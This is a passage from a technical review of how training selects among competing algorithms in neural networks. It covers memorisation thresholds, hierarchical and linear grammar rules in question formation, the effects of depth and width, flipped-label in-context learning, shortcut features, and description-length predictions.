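A harder test was to predict when networks trained on more urns would switch to memorising. As predicted, the time to switch rose faster than in proportion to *K*. However, the last two switches, with 256 and 512 urns, departed from the predicted curve as progress towards memorisation slowed. These runs lasted up to 10 million steps and needed a gradually falling learning rate. With a constant learning rate, networks often levelled off before fully matching the memorising predictor, a plateau the formula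 does not account for. In regression, a falling rate corrected this with a 500-step warm-up but not with a 5,000-step one.

The complexity estimates are another weak point, since the size of a predictor's compressed code may be a poor guide to how easily a transformer can implement it. In three classification settings, networks with few training items memorised more than the formula predicted, so the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five to improve the fit. The formula also requires researchers to supply the candidate predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it with two candidates, only after an initial period of training and only on sequences from the training tasks, so it does not yet explain the choice among all four Markov strategies.

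The formula also has no term for the seed or for how quickly each circuit forms, and the results for *K*₁* suggest that this is a gap. Slowing the induction head roughly doubled *K*₁* without changing Δ*L* or the complexity estimates. Refitting the three parameters might account for the change, but the formula would not have predicted it.

The two accounts also make different predictions about very long training. According to the formula, training eventually selects memorisation whenever it has a lower loss, however complex it is. If *K*₂* is a true capacity limit, a network trained on more tasks than that will keep the general solution however long it trains. Training networks for far longer, with more tasks than the estimated threshold, would help to distinguish the two accounts, although a finite run could not prove that memorisation would never occur.

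## Word-order rules and hierarchical rules in grammar learning

In grammar learning, as in the bracket task, the competing solutions can both be general rules, whereas in the regression and Markov-chain tasks one of them always memorised the training tasks. The best-studied case in grammar learning is turning English statements into questions.

### The question-formation test

To turn "The dog does sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. A statement with a relative clause, such as "that do sleep", can contain two auxiliaries. A linear rule moves the first one, while a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause and so depends on how the words group into phrases.

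| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The dog does sleep. | Does the dog sleep? | Does the dog sleep? |
| The dog does chase the cats that do sleep. | Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep? | Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep? |
| The dog that doesn't bark does sleep. | Doesn't the dog that bark does sleep? | Does the dog that doesn't bark sleep? |

The training questions are formed from only the first two kinds of statement, so both rules fit all of them. The test uses questions formed from the third kind. In the other half of the training examples, the network only has to copy a statement. These examples include the third kind, so the network has seen its structure before the test.

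Researchers usually score only the first word of the question. A network scores 100% on the test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one. Guessing among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" gives 25%.

The test comes from linguistics, where Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing questions of the third kind. Other linguists dispute how rare these questions are.

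### Architecture and seed in recurrent networks

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) looked for the network features that create such a bias. They trained pairs of recurrent networks, one to process the statement and the other to produce the output, and varied the type of recurrent unit and attention. Location-based attention selects positions in the statement without using the words at those positions, while content-based attention takes the words into account. The table gives the median test score over 100 runs.

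| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Neither feature has a consistent effect. Changing from location-based to content-based attention raised the simple network's score but lowered the GRU's. Part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM seems to come from the GRU's bounded internal values. Unbounded values make counting easier, and a network can track word order by counting words. When McCoy and colleagues bounded the LSTM's values, its score with location-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the bound from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

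The seed mattered too. Across runs that differed in nothing else, simple networks with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17% to 90%.

These differences reflect which rule training selects. When the researchers added training questions that fit only one rule, the GRU without attention learned whichever rule those questions fit, with 100% first-word accuracy.

A second task showed that a network can score well on questions without having a general preference for hierarchical rules. The network had to change a sentence such as "The dog near the cats slept" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("sleeps"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun ("sleep"). No design that processed words in sequence had a median score above 5%, including those that had done well on questions. Networks built around the correct syntax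 tree of each sentence scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. With incorrect trees, they scored 5% and 7%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a reliable hierarchical bias may require syntactic structure in the architecture.

### Long training and depth in transformers

Transformers have no built-in syntax trees, and early studies found that they also followed the linear rule. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that many transformers learn the hierarchical rule if training continues long after they have mastered the training distribution. The average test score on questions was below 40% when training stopped once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had levelled off. After 300,000 steps, the average had at least doubled.

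Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. Unlike in ordinary grokking, the early solution is already a general rule that works perfectly on new sentences of the familiar kinds. The later change was not visible in the training loss, which had been flat since about step 10,000.

Among networks with two to ten layers, those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. All depths reached similar training losses, so poor optimization does not explain why the shallowest and deepest networks failed to learn it.

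Murty and colleagues compared three internal measures as predictors of the best depth. Weight norm and the sparsity of attention grew in networks of every depth, so they did not identify the best one. The third measure, tree-structuredness, is how closely a network's computation resembles one that builds a vector for each phrase independently of the surrounding words. It was highest at the best depth on both tasks. The evidence is promising but limited, because the comparison covered only three depths per task. In networks that failed the test, the trees that best matched the computation were also close to the correct syntax, so a roughly correct tree is not enough for a network to pass.

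### Which training objectives lead to the hierarchical rule

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) suggests another reason for the early failures. The earlier studies trained networks only to produce the output sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues used language modelling, which trains a network to predict every word of both the input and output sentences. For a statement and question with 21 tokens in total, the loss covers all 21 in language modelling, but only the ten or so in the question under the older objective.

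Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each:

- **Language modelling** predicts every token from the ones before it.
- **Sequence-to-sequence** training uses one network to read the input and another to produce the output.
- **Prefix language modelling** uses a single network but counts only the output in the loss.
- **Classification** predicts just the deciding word, such as the auxiliary that should move.
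- **Cloze completion** fills in blanks where the auxiliary or verb could go.

Only language modelling gave high test scores on all five tasks. It averaged 76% on English questions, with some seeds at 100% and others much lower. Sequence-to-sequence transformers still failed on questions at depths from 2 to 16 layers, so training longer and adjusting the depth were not enough. A two-layer GRU also learned the hierarchical rule for questions with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training. This result weakens the earlier conclusion that syntax has to be part of the architecture.

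However, predicting the input sentence is not necessary. With 12 layers, prefix language modelling averaged 60% on English questions, and three of the five seeds scored 100%. On German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, it matched language modelling in some settings.

A network can also score well by following a third rule, which is to make the verb agree with the first noun. Sequence-to-sequence transformers did well on the tense task, but the subject is always the first noun in its test sentences. Their tree-structuredness was low throughout training, and probes for each word's grammatical category were about 50% accurate, compared with 99% in the language models. Ahuja and colleagues therefore doubt that the sequence-to-sequence models had learned the hierarchical rule.

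### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also searched for parts of the trained networks that followed each rule. They froze the weights and used 100 test examples to learn which attention heads to keep. In a network that scored 30% on the test after 15,000 steps, one subset of heads scored 100% and another scored 0%. Both subsets were accurate on familiar sentences.

A subnetwork for the linear rule appeared at about step 6,000 and one for the hierarchical rule at about step 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. Both remained for the rest of training, but the network's behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule as that rule's subnetwork took control of the output.

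Two controls make it less likely that the search itself created these subnetworks. The search found neither subnetwork in networks with random weights. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, the search found no linear subnetwork in 128 attempts with different settings. The result may not hold for every architecture, since networks with one head per layer scored about 70% on the test but had no subnetwork for either rule.

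### Comparing grammars by posterior probability

The hierarchical rule looks more complicated than the linear one when the task is only to choose an auxiliary. Ahuja and colleagues argue that it may be simpler when a network has to model whole sentences. They tested this on a reduced agreement task by writing grammars that generate the training sentences and comparing their posterior probabilities. For a grammar *G* and data *D*,

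$$\log p(G\mid D)=\log p(D\mid G)+\log p(G)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term measures fit. The second is the prior, which halves with each extra nonterminal (a symbol that stands for a phrase or for the rest of a sentence) and also falls as the number of rules grows. With their signs reversed, the two terms form a two-part description length.

The hierarchical grammar was context-free, so its rules can place phrases inside phrases. The linear grammar was regular, so it generates a sentence from left to right, one word at a time. A regular grammar needs separate symbols for noun phrases before and after the verb, because the sentence continues differently after each, whereas a context-free grammar can use the same symbols in both places.

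Ahuja and colleagues also scored two other grammars. The list grammar stores every sentence type, where a type is a sequence of word categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The one-state grammar lets any category follow any other. They scored all four grammars on two datasets, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12. Every sentence type was consistent with both agreement rules.

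| Data | Grammar | Nonterminals | Rules | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 types | Hierarchical | 25 | 38 | −367 | −639 | **−1,006** |
| | Linear | 41 | 63 | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| | List | – | – | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| | One-state | – | – | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |
| 12 types | Hierarchical | 15 | 21 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| | Linear | 14 | 22 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
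| | List | – | – | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| | One-state | – | – | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

The list fits best because it gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, for a negative log likelihood of 120 × ln 120 = 574. But its prior is extremely low because it stores every type. The hierarchical grammar fits slightly worse than the linear one, but its log prior is 252 higher, for a net advantage of 229.

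Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences from each dataset. The networks gave the main verb the hierarchical form almost every time with 120 types, but only about half the time with 12, which indicates no consistent preference.

The posterior predicts the first result. It matches the second only because the comparison included the one-state grammar, which favors neither agreement rule. The paper's introduction describes this as a case in which regular grammars beat hierarchical ones, but the hierarchical grammar still scores above the competing linear one (−203 against −220). Comparing only those two would have predicted the hierarchical rule for both datasets, which is wrong for the second. The one-state grammar also ignores word order, so it is a poor model of anything else that the networks learned.

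The researchers also simplified the grammars with a search algorithm. On 120 types, this cut the hierarchical grammar's lead over the linear grammar from 229 to 67 (−984 against −1,051). Much of the original gap therefore came from how the researchers had written the linear grammar. On 12 types, the simplified context-free grammar scored highest, at −155, but it now generated sentences with either kind of agreement. This better explains the networks' lack of preference, since a grammar of this kind can still represent word order.

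The ranking on 120 types held for a wide range of priors. The main weakness is that the prediction was tested on only two datasets. The posterior also does not depend on the network, so it cannot explain why two-layer transformers trained on the 12 types followed the linear rule while deeper ones had no clear preference. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) add in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that this account does not explain why networks learn the hierarchical rule late in training or why runs with different random seeds learn different rules.

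### Sentence complexity and diversity

Qin and colleagues traced the choice of rule to the statements that networks only had to copy. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The dog that doesn't bark does sleep". In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end. The researchers kept all the training questions, changed the copied statements, and trained networks from 50 random seeds on each dataset.

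When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Making 1% of the statements right-branching sharply lowered the median test score. With 99% right-branching statements, networks consistently applied the linear rule and scored 0%. Without any centre-embedded statements, none of the networks trained from 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule, but they scored about 25%, the level of guessing. Networks therefore needed some experience of centre-embedded sentences to apply even the linear rule to them.

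A plausible explanation is that predicting the verb in a centre-embedded sentence requires remembering a subject from several words earlier. In right-branching sentences, the subject is close to the verb, so word order is enough. This may also help explain why the training objective matters, since a language model is trained to predict the verb when it first appears, whereas a sequence-to-sequence network can copy it from the input. This can't be the whole explanation, because prefix language modelling partly succeeds.

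The variety of sentence structures separately affected which rule networks learned. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 and varied the number of different syntax trees among them. With fewer than five trees, networks memorised structures. Those trained on a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to that structure and similar ones but guessed on very different ones. Training was unstable with between about five and 20 trees, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the general rule. This resembles the effect of task diversity, although here the number of examples stayed fixed.

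### Why mixed data gives unstable runs

Many networks never settled on either rule. Their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed at 100% while their test scores swung widely during training. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average change in test accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

$$TV=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}|.$$

A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6, while one that rises steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a total variation below 0.01.

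Across five mixtures of copied statements, every stable run ended near 0% or 100%. Mixtures dominated by one kind of sentence usually led to the corresponding rule. More balanced mixtures produced unstable runs more often, and even their stable runs could learn different rules. With 10% right-branching statements, some seeds led to the hierarchical rule and others to the linear one. Stability does not guarantee that a network has learned a general rule, because networks that memorised a few structures were also stable.

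Qin and colleagues explain the instability as competition between the two kinds of sentence, which favour different rules. Ahuja and colleagues found coexisting subnetworks, which fits this explanation. Both subnetworks answer every training question correctly, so the loss on those questions does little to keep either one in control of the network's output. But nobody has shown that the swings in accuracy occur when the network switches from one subnetwork to the other.

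The swings may also exaggerate the internal change. If the two auxiliaries have nearly equal probabilities, a small shift can reverse many answers. Li and colleagues use the average probability that a network gives to the main auxiliary, a more gradual measure, in their own question-formation experiment. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also uses the question task in a study of how outcomes vary across seeds and scales.

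Because seeds disagree, an average near 50% on the 12 sentence types in the grammar comparison could mean either that each network has no preference or that some networks follow one rule and some the other.

### Other architectures and natural text

These experiments used artificial sentences with vocabularies of about 75 words. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of test to networks with a built-in stack, a form of memory suited to nested phrases. Natural text makes the evidence for each rule harder to control. Ahuja and colleagues cite Mueller and Linzen (2023), who found that pretraining on Wikipedia or on speech to children gave sequence-to-sequence transformers a hierarchical bias, and that this took far less text when it was speech to children.

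*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes a way to test which sentences in natural text matter. The researchers remove sentences in which a noun of a different number comes between a subject and its verb, because these directly support the hierarchical rule for agreement. They also remove sentences with deeply embedded clauses, which may support it indirectly.

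## How width, depth and parameter count change the selection

In question formation, networks of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. Size also affected the outcome in most other tasks, but not always in the same direction. One reason is that a larger network differs from a smaller one in at least four ways that can affect selection.

### Four effects of a larger network

Size limits which algorithms a network can represent, as with the reach of the reliable method in graph connectivity.

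A wider network also starts with more candidate circuits. Suppose each neuron has a 1% chance of starting with weights that can grow into a useful part of a given algorithm. The chance that a layer contains at least one such neuron is 47% with 64 neurons and 99.4% with 512. But the extra neurons also give competing algorithms more starting points, so this effect alone doesn't favour any of them.

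Song and Ye found that larger networks also memorised faster. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) describe a related effect on shortcuts in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Making a network much larger than necessary to fit its training data can lower its average test error but raise its error on minority groups, the examples for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible.

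Suppose the background gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 training images, and a noisier view of the object gives it for 900. A network that relies on the background has 50 exceptions to memorise, compared with 100 for one that relies on the object. If researchers keep all 50 exceptions to the background rule but only 50 of the 950 images it labels correctly, the background gives the wrong label for half of the new dataset and the object for about a tenth. Sagawa and colleagues found that removing majority examples like this lowered minority error in large networks. Giving minority examples more weight did not, perhaps because it leaves the number of exceptions unchanged.

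Finally, size can affect how far a network's features move during training.

### When extra width makes training lazy

Whether width leads to lazy training depends on how researchers scale the weights and the learning rate. Consider a network with one hidden layer of *n* neurons,

$$f(x)=s\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where φ is a nonlinear function, *s* is a fixed constant, and the weights *a_i* and *w_i* start at a typical size of 1. A gradient step with learning rate η changes each weight by about η*s*. The changes in all *n* neurons push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about η*ns*².

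If *s* = 1/√*n*, the output changes by about η at any width, so the same learning rate works for every network. But each weight moves by only η/√*n*, which for η = 1 is 0.1 with 100 neurons and 0.01 with 10,000. The wider network fits the data while its features hardly change, which is called lazy training.

If *s* = 1/*n*, the output changes by only η/*n*, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to *n*. With η = *n*, each weight moves by about 1 at any width, and the features still change. The maximal update parameterization extends this idea to deep networks by setting each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that the features change by about the same amount at any width.

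An experiment that uses the same learning rate for every width may therefore measure a change of training regime as well as the effect of extra neurons. Weight scale also has an effect when network size is fixed. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that, for three of the activation functions tested, multiplying the input to each activation function by a larger constant made untrained networks compute more complex functions.

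### Where the directions conflict

The table compares the effects of size in the tasks described so far.

| Task | Wider or larger network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | – | Only networks with two or more layers learned NESTED |
| Modular addition | Favours the Pizza | Fewer networks pass the test for circular embeddings |
| Modular division | Memorises before it generalises | Inconclusive |
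| Permutations | Little effect within a model family | – |
| Sorting | Favours the one-stage solution | Four-layer networks rarely rely on the first attention layer alone |
| Graph connectivity | – | Extends the reach but does not ensure the general algorithm |
| Image labels | In-context learning lasts longer | No consistent effect |
| Markov chains | A larger task vector favours memorising | An extra layer in the second feed-forward part favours memorising |
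| Question formation | – | Intermediate depths favour the hierarchical rule |

Extra width helped the general strategy in the image-label task, while extra capacity helped memorisation in the Markov-chain task, probably because a different part of the network grew in each task.

Depth helps when an algorithm needs more sequential steps than a shallow network can take, but this does not explain why the deepest networks did worse at question formation.

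### Two-peaked outcomes across seeds

With one run per size, a researcher cannot tell whether size changes what a network can learn or only how often it learns it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* therefore trained transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds for each size. The networks trained on problems of length up to 35 and were tested on problems of length 40. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of successful runs and one of failures.

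The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly when width reached two attention heads per layer, or depth reached three layers. The share of successful runs then rose gradually, and the most common result changed from failure to success only at a larger size. Someone who trained a single network per size would therefore probably overestimate the minimum size. The paper treats the point where successes first appear as the minimum capacity for the task, but a smaller network that failed in all 200 runs could still have a success rate of about 1%.

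The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so they were not an artefact of marking each answer right or wrong.

In a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as four-layer networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, but over part of the range fewer runs succeeded. For example, if the accuracy of successful runs rises from 80% to 90% while their share falls from 60% to 40%, and failures score zero, average accuracy falls from 48% to 36%. One-layer networks never counted reliably beyond the training length, however wide they were, so width could not replace depth in this task.

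These experiments keep the task and the training limit fixed as size changes. However, the paper gives only one learning rate per task, so the results for width may partly reflect a change in how far the features moved. Adding layers also added parameters, so the results for depth don't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

The same paper trained networks on question formation with 80 seeds per depth, using data in which 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded. Three-layer networks scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and a few scored 0%. The extra layers made each network apply one rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule that was. The paper concludes that three-layer networks lack the capacity for either rule, although it did not test whether they can represent them.

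Its evidence from pretrained models is weaker. The researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, then trained them on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model failed to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher, but it trained for five epochs instead of two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training time.

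### Following labels that contradict earlier learning

Larger language models have also tended to follow their context more when it contradicts what they learned in training. Suppose a prompt labels every enthusiastic film review "negative" and every hostile one "positive", then ends with another enthusiastic review for the model to label. The model will output "negative" if it follows the examples and "positive" if it relies on the usual meanings of the labels.

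*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this with 16 examples per class. It scored answers against the normal labels, so accuracy below 50% means a model followed the flipped ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, while that of small models hardly changed.

The best evidence about size comes from Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and shared the same data and training procedure. Their accuracy on flipped labels fell as low as 31%. This comparison separates size from data, but a larger model trained on the same data also uses more computation and usually fits the data better. The comparison with GPT-3 is less useful because the paper's claim about size is partly circular there. No GPT-3 model scored well below guessing, including the one with 175 billion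 parameters, and the paper counts them all as "small" because they behaved alike.

Fine-tuning can change the result at a fixed model size. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, none of the three PaLM models scored below chance on flipped labels. The tuned models did learn arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" better, so they had not simply become worse at using examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) fine-tuned models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. These models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones at every size, although the tuning data contained no flipped labels.

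Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, propose that small models use only the most important features, while larger ones use more features and so also pick up more noise. In their simplified regression model, size is the rank *r* of the attention matrix, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use. After long pretraining prompts, the error on a prompt with *M* examples is approximately

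$$U+\frac{(r+1)S+rU+r\sigma^2}{M}.$$

*S* is the strength of the signal in the directions the model uses, *U* is its strength in the directions the model doesn't use, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. A higher rank can reduce *U* but increases the second term. If four directions contain the whole signal, with *S* = 1, σ² = 0.5 and *M* = 16, raising the rank from 4 to 8 increases the error from 0.44 to 0.81.

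This explains why random label errors could hurt larger models more, but not why only large models follow labels that are all flipped. The prediction in this regression model is proportional to the example labels, so reversing every label reverses the prediction at any rank. The model also has no prior label meanings for the examples to override. Shi and colleagues found that flipped labels affected larger Llama models more, but their theory explains only part of that result.

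More recent evidence supports a trend with size but not a fixed threshold. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measured the margin in favour of the flipped label in four Qwen3 models. It rose from −0.03 nats (units of natural logarithm) at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.14, 0.35 and then 1.05 at 8 billion, which is odds of about 2.9 to 1. The influence of the label words fell from 1.03 to 0.73 times that of the examples.

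Smaller models can sometimes follow flipped labels too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped-label tasks from context, including some with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters and designs other than the standard transformer. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels only about half the time on two sentiment tasks. The paper also reports that they never overrode the labels' usual meanings, but its measure counts only answers that match both the true and the flipped label, which no answer can do when the two differ.

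### Depth at a fixed parameter count

Adding layers normally adds parameters, so a fair test of depth has to remove them elsewhere. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, did this by narrowing the feed-forward layers. With vectors of size *d* and feed-forward width *d*_ff, each layer has about

$$2d\,d_{\text{ff}}+4d^2$$

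parameters. At the usual ratio, *d*_ff = 4*d*, this comes to 12*d*². Doubling the number of layers leaves 6*d*² for each, so *d*_ff has to shrink to *d*.

In one study, researchers built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and varied the depth within each family. They pretrained all the models on the same amount of text, then fine-tuned them on tasks that required new combinations of familiar words and structures. Deeper models generally did better, but most of the gain came from the first few layers, and on three of the four tasks accuracy levelled off by about two to six layers. Depth helped mostly with familiar words in new roles, and even the deepest models in the largest family failed systematically on new sentence structures.

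Deeper models also predicted text better, which could have explained their advantage. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints that predicted text equally well, and separately compared models at points where they fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. The deeper models still generalised better in both comparisons. The study separates the effect of depth from those of total size and fit more clearly than the other experiments here. But every layer kept full-sized attention, so deeper models had more attention parameters and fewer feed-forward ones. The extra attention parameters may explain some of the benefit. The study measured accuracy and did not identify the algorithms the models used.

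### Depth and easily available features

Depth can also strengthen a preference for shortcuts. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They built inputs from a core feature *z_c* and a shortcut feature *z_s*:

$$x=\alpha_c z_c w_c+\alpha_s z_s w_s.$$

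The vectors *w* are random directions, and a larger α makes a feature more available. In the depth experiment, the core feature alone predicted the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut alone 85%, but the shortcut's α was 64 times larger. These scales don't affect the best possible classifier, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. This bias increased with depth. All the networks learned from the same kind of data, but the main experiments did not hold the parameter count fixed, so differences in parameter count may explain part of the effect.

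Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network has no bias towards available features, whereas a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. μ is how far the feature's average in each class lies from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut once its α is more than about 1.24 times that of the other feature. The rule gives only the direction of the bias. It also assumes lazy training, and it cannot explain the effect of depth because it covers only one hidden layer.

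*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the idea to realistic datasets. It uses the linear approximation from lazy training to estimate which directions a network learns fastest, then measures availability by how closely a set of labels aligns with those directions.

It is less clear whether scale can overcome shortcuts. In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a simple digit to a more complex photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit, even at larger sizes. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the task and reports that networks generally do learn to use the photograph, when one examines only the highest-ranked components of what they have learned. A network may therefore learn a feature that has little influence on its final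 answer, much as some grammar networks contained a subnetwork for a rule they did not follow.

The preference also depends on the activation function. In similar experiments, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted networks towards either image by changing only this function. With enough training, however, the networks came to rely mainly on the simple features, so comparing networks of different sizes can give different results depending on when training stops.

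## Criteria proposed for predicting the selected algorithm

An ideal criterion would use only what researchers know before training to score each algorithm that fits the training data, and training would select the algorithm with the best score. Existing proposals fall short because most need someone to list the candidate algorithms first, and several need measurements from trained networks.

### Description length and the amount of data

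Two-part description length predicts that the selected rule can change as the dataset grows. Suppose one rule takes 20 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, while another takes 500 bits and is always right. For each example, correcting the first rule's errors costs

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9=0.469\text{ bits}.$$

The short rule's total is about 255 bits with 500 examples and 958 with 2,000, compared with 500 bits for the exact rule. The totals are equal at 480/0.469, or about 1,020 examples, so the short rule should win below that size and the exact rule above it.

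*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real networks switch in this way. The networks were trained to classify handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. In one setup, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while its colour was easier to learn but gave the right label only 75% of the time. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when they have few training images and shape when they have many.

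In another setup, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right 85% of the time. Colour together with a column of pixels at the edge of the image gave the label exactly, but only if the network memorised 100 different pixel patterns. Here the theory predicts that networks will use shape on medium-sized datasets and abandon it on large ones, so extra data would make them less reliable on images with unfamiliar patterns.

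To estimate how many bits each rule takes to state, Marty and colleagues used a method called prequential coding. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, starting afresh with more and more examples. The length of the rule is the total extra loss before the networks reach their final performance:

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)\big],$$

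where *p_i* is the network trained on the first *i* − 1 examples and *p_N* is the final one. For example, if the loss is 0.8 bits above its final level for the first 200 examples and 0.1 bits above it for the next 1,000, the rule's length is 160 + 100 = 260 bits.

The researchers then compared the dataset size at which the theory predicted that networks would switch features with the size at which they did. They measured a network's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature between images and recording how far accuracy fell. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all the configurations, but the networks switched gradually, not abruptly as the theory predicts. The theory assumes that each candidate uses a separate set of features, whereas a network can use some of each.

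This is the best test of description length so far, but it covers only simple images and networks with two hidden layers, partly because prequential coding requires so many training runs. The method also treats a rule as short if networks learn it from few examples, so the result may reflect ease of learning as much as simplicity in any other sense. Researchers can make the prediction before the main training run, but they must first train other networks on each feature separately.

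Two earlier uses of the same idea were only partly right. The grammar posterior failed on the smaller dataset, and the posterior odds for task diversity did not account for how quickly circuits form.

### How the description language affects the prediction

If a different language needed 800 bits for the exact rule in the example above, the switch would come at about 1,660 examples instead of 1,020. Enough data will outweigh any fixed difference between languages when one rule fits better than another, but if both fit perfectly, as EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED do, the choice between them depends on the language no matter how much data there is.

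In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) give an example in which two measures of simplicity conflict. They trained a transformer to output 1 only if all 20 bits of a string were 1. Half of the training strings were all ones, and the others had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The last five bits were therefore always 1, so the rule "the first 15 bits are all 1" also fits the training data.

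Written as polynomials, the two rules are products of 20 and 15 variables, so a lowest-degree criterion selects the 15-bit rule. In a language based on attention, the 20-bit rule is the shorter program. It takes one line that checks for a 0 anywhere in the string, while ignoring the last five bits requires an extra instruction. The transformer was 100% accurate when the 0 was among the last five bits, as expected if training selects the shorter program. The researchers report that the result does not hold for MLPs, which suggests that a useful description language has to match the architecture.

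The formal requirements on a description language do little to narrow the choice. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, accept any assignment of lengths ℓ(*f*) to rules *f* that satisfies

$$\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)}\le 1.$$

This condition allows at most 2^*k* rules of *k* bits or less, but it does not determine which rules they are.

Even in a reasonable language, the shortest rule that fits the training data may be a shortcut. Suppose a network must recognise strings of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones, and it trains on every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 are positive, so listing them may take fewer bits than stating the general rule, but the list misclassifies every longer positive string.

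Yang and colleagues also show that the shortest rule can change when a model reads less of its input. They trained transformers to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). One version read all the working so far, and the other read only the subproblem it was solving. Both learned from the same steps and the same correct next tokens. Only the first version could learn a rule that used cues from outside the subproblem, such as an earlier result that happened to equal the answer.

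They prove that if a rule that reads all the working is shorter than every rule that fits the training data from the subproblem alone, it must answer some training subproblem differently when that subproblem appears by itself. The experiments broadly agree with the theorem. Both versions were nearly perfect when the working was no longer than 595 tokens, the limit in training. Beyond that, the version that read everything became much less accurate, while the other stayed accurate except on the longest examples.

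However, the version that read everything also had to process sequences longer than any it had seen in training, while most of the subproblems stayed within familiar lengths. Ordinary difficulty with longer sequences could therefore explain much of the difference. The experiments also compared accuracy, not the description lengths of the learned rules.

### Short programs and longer inputs

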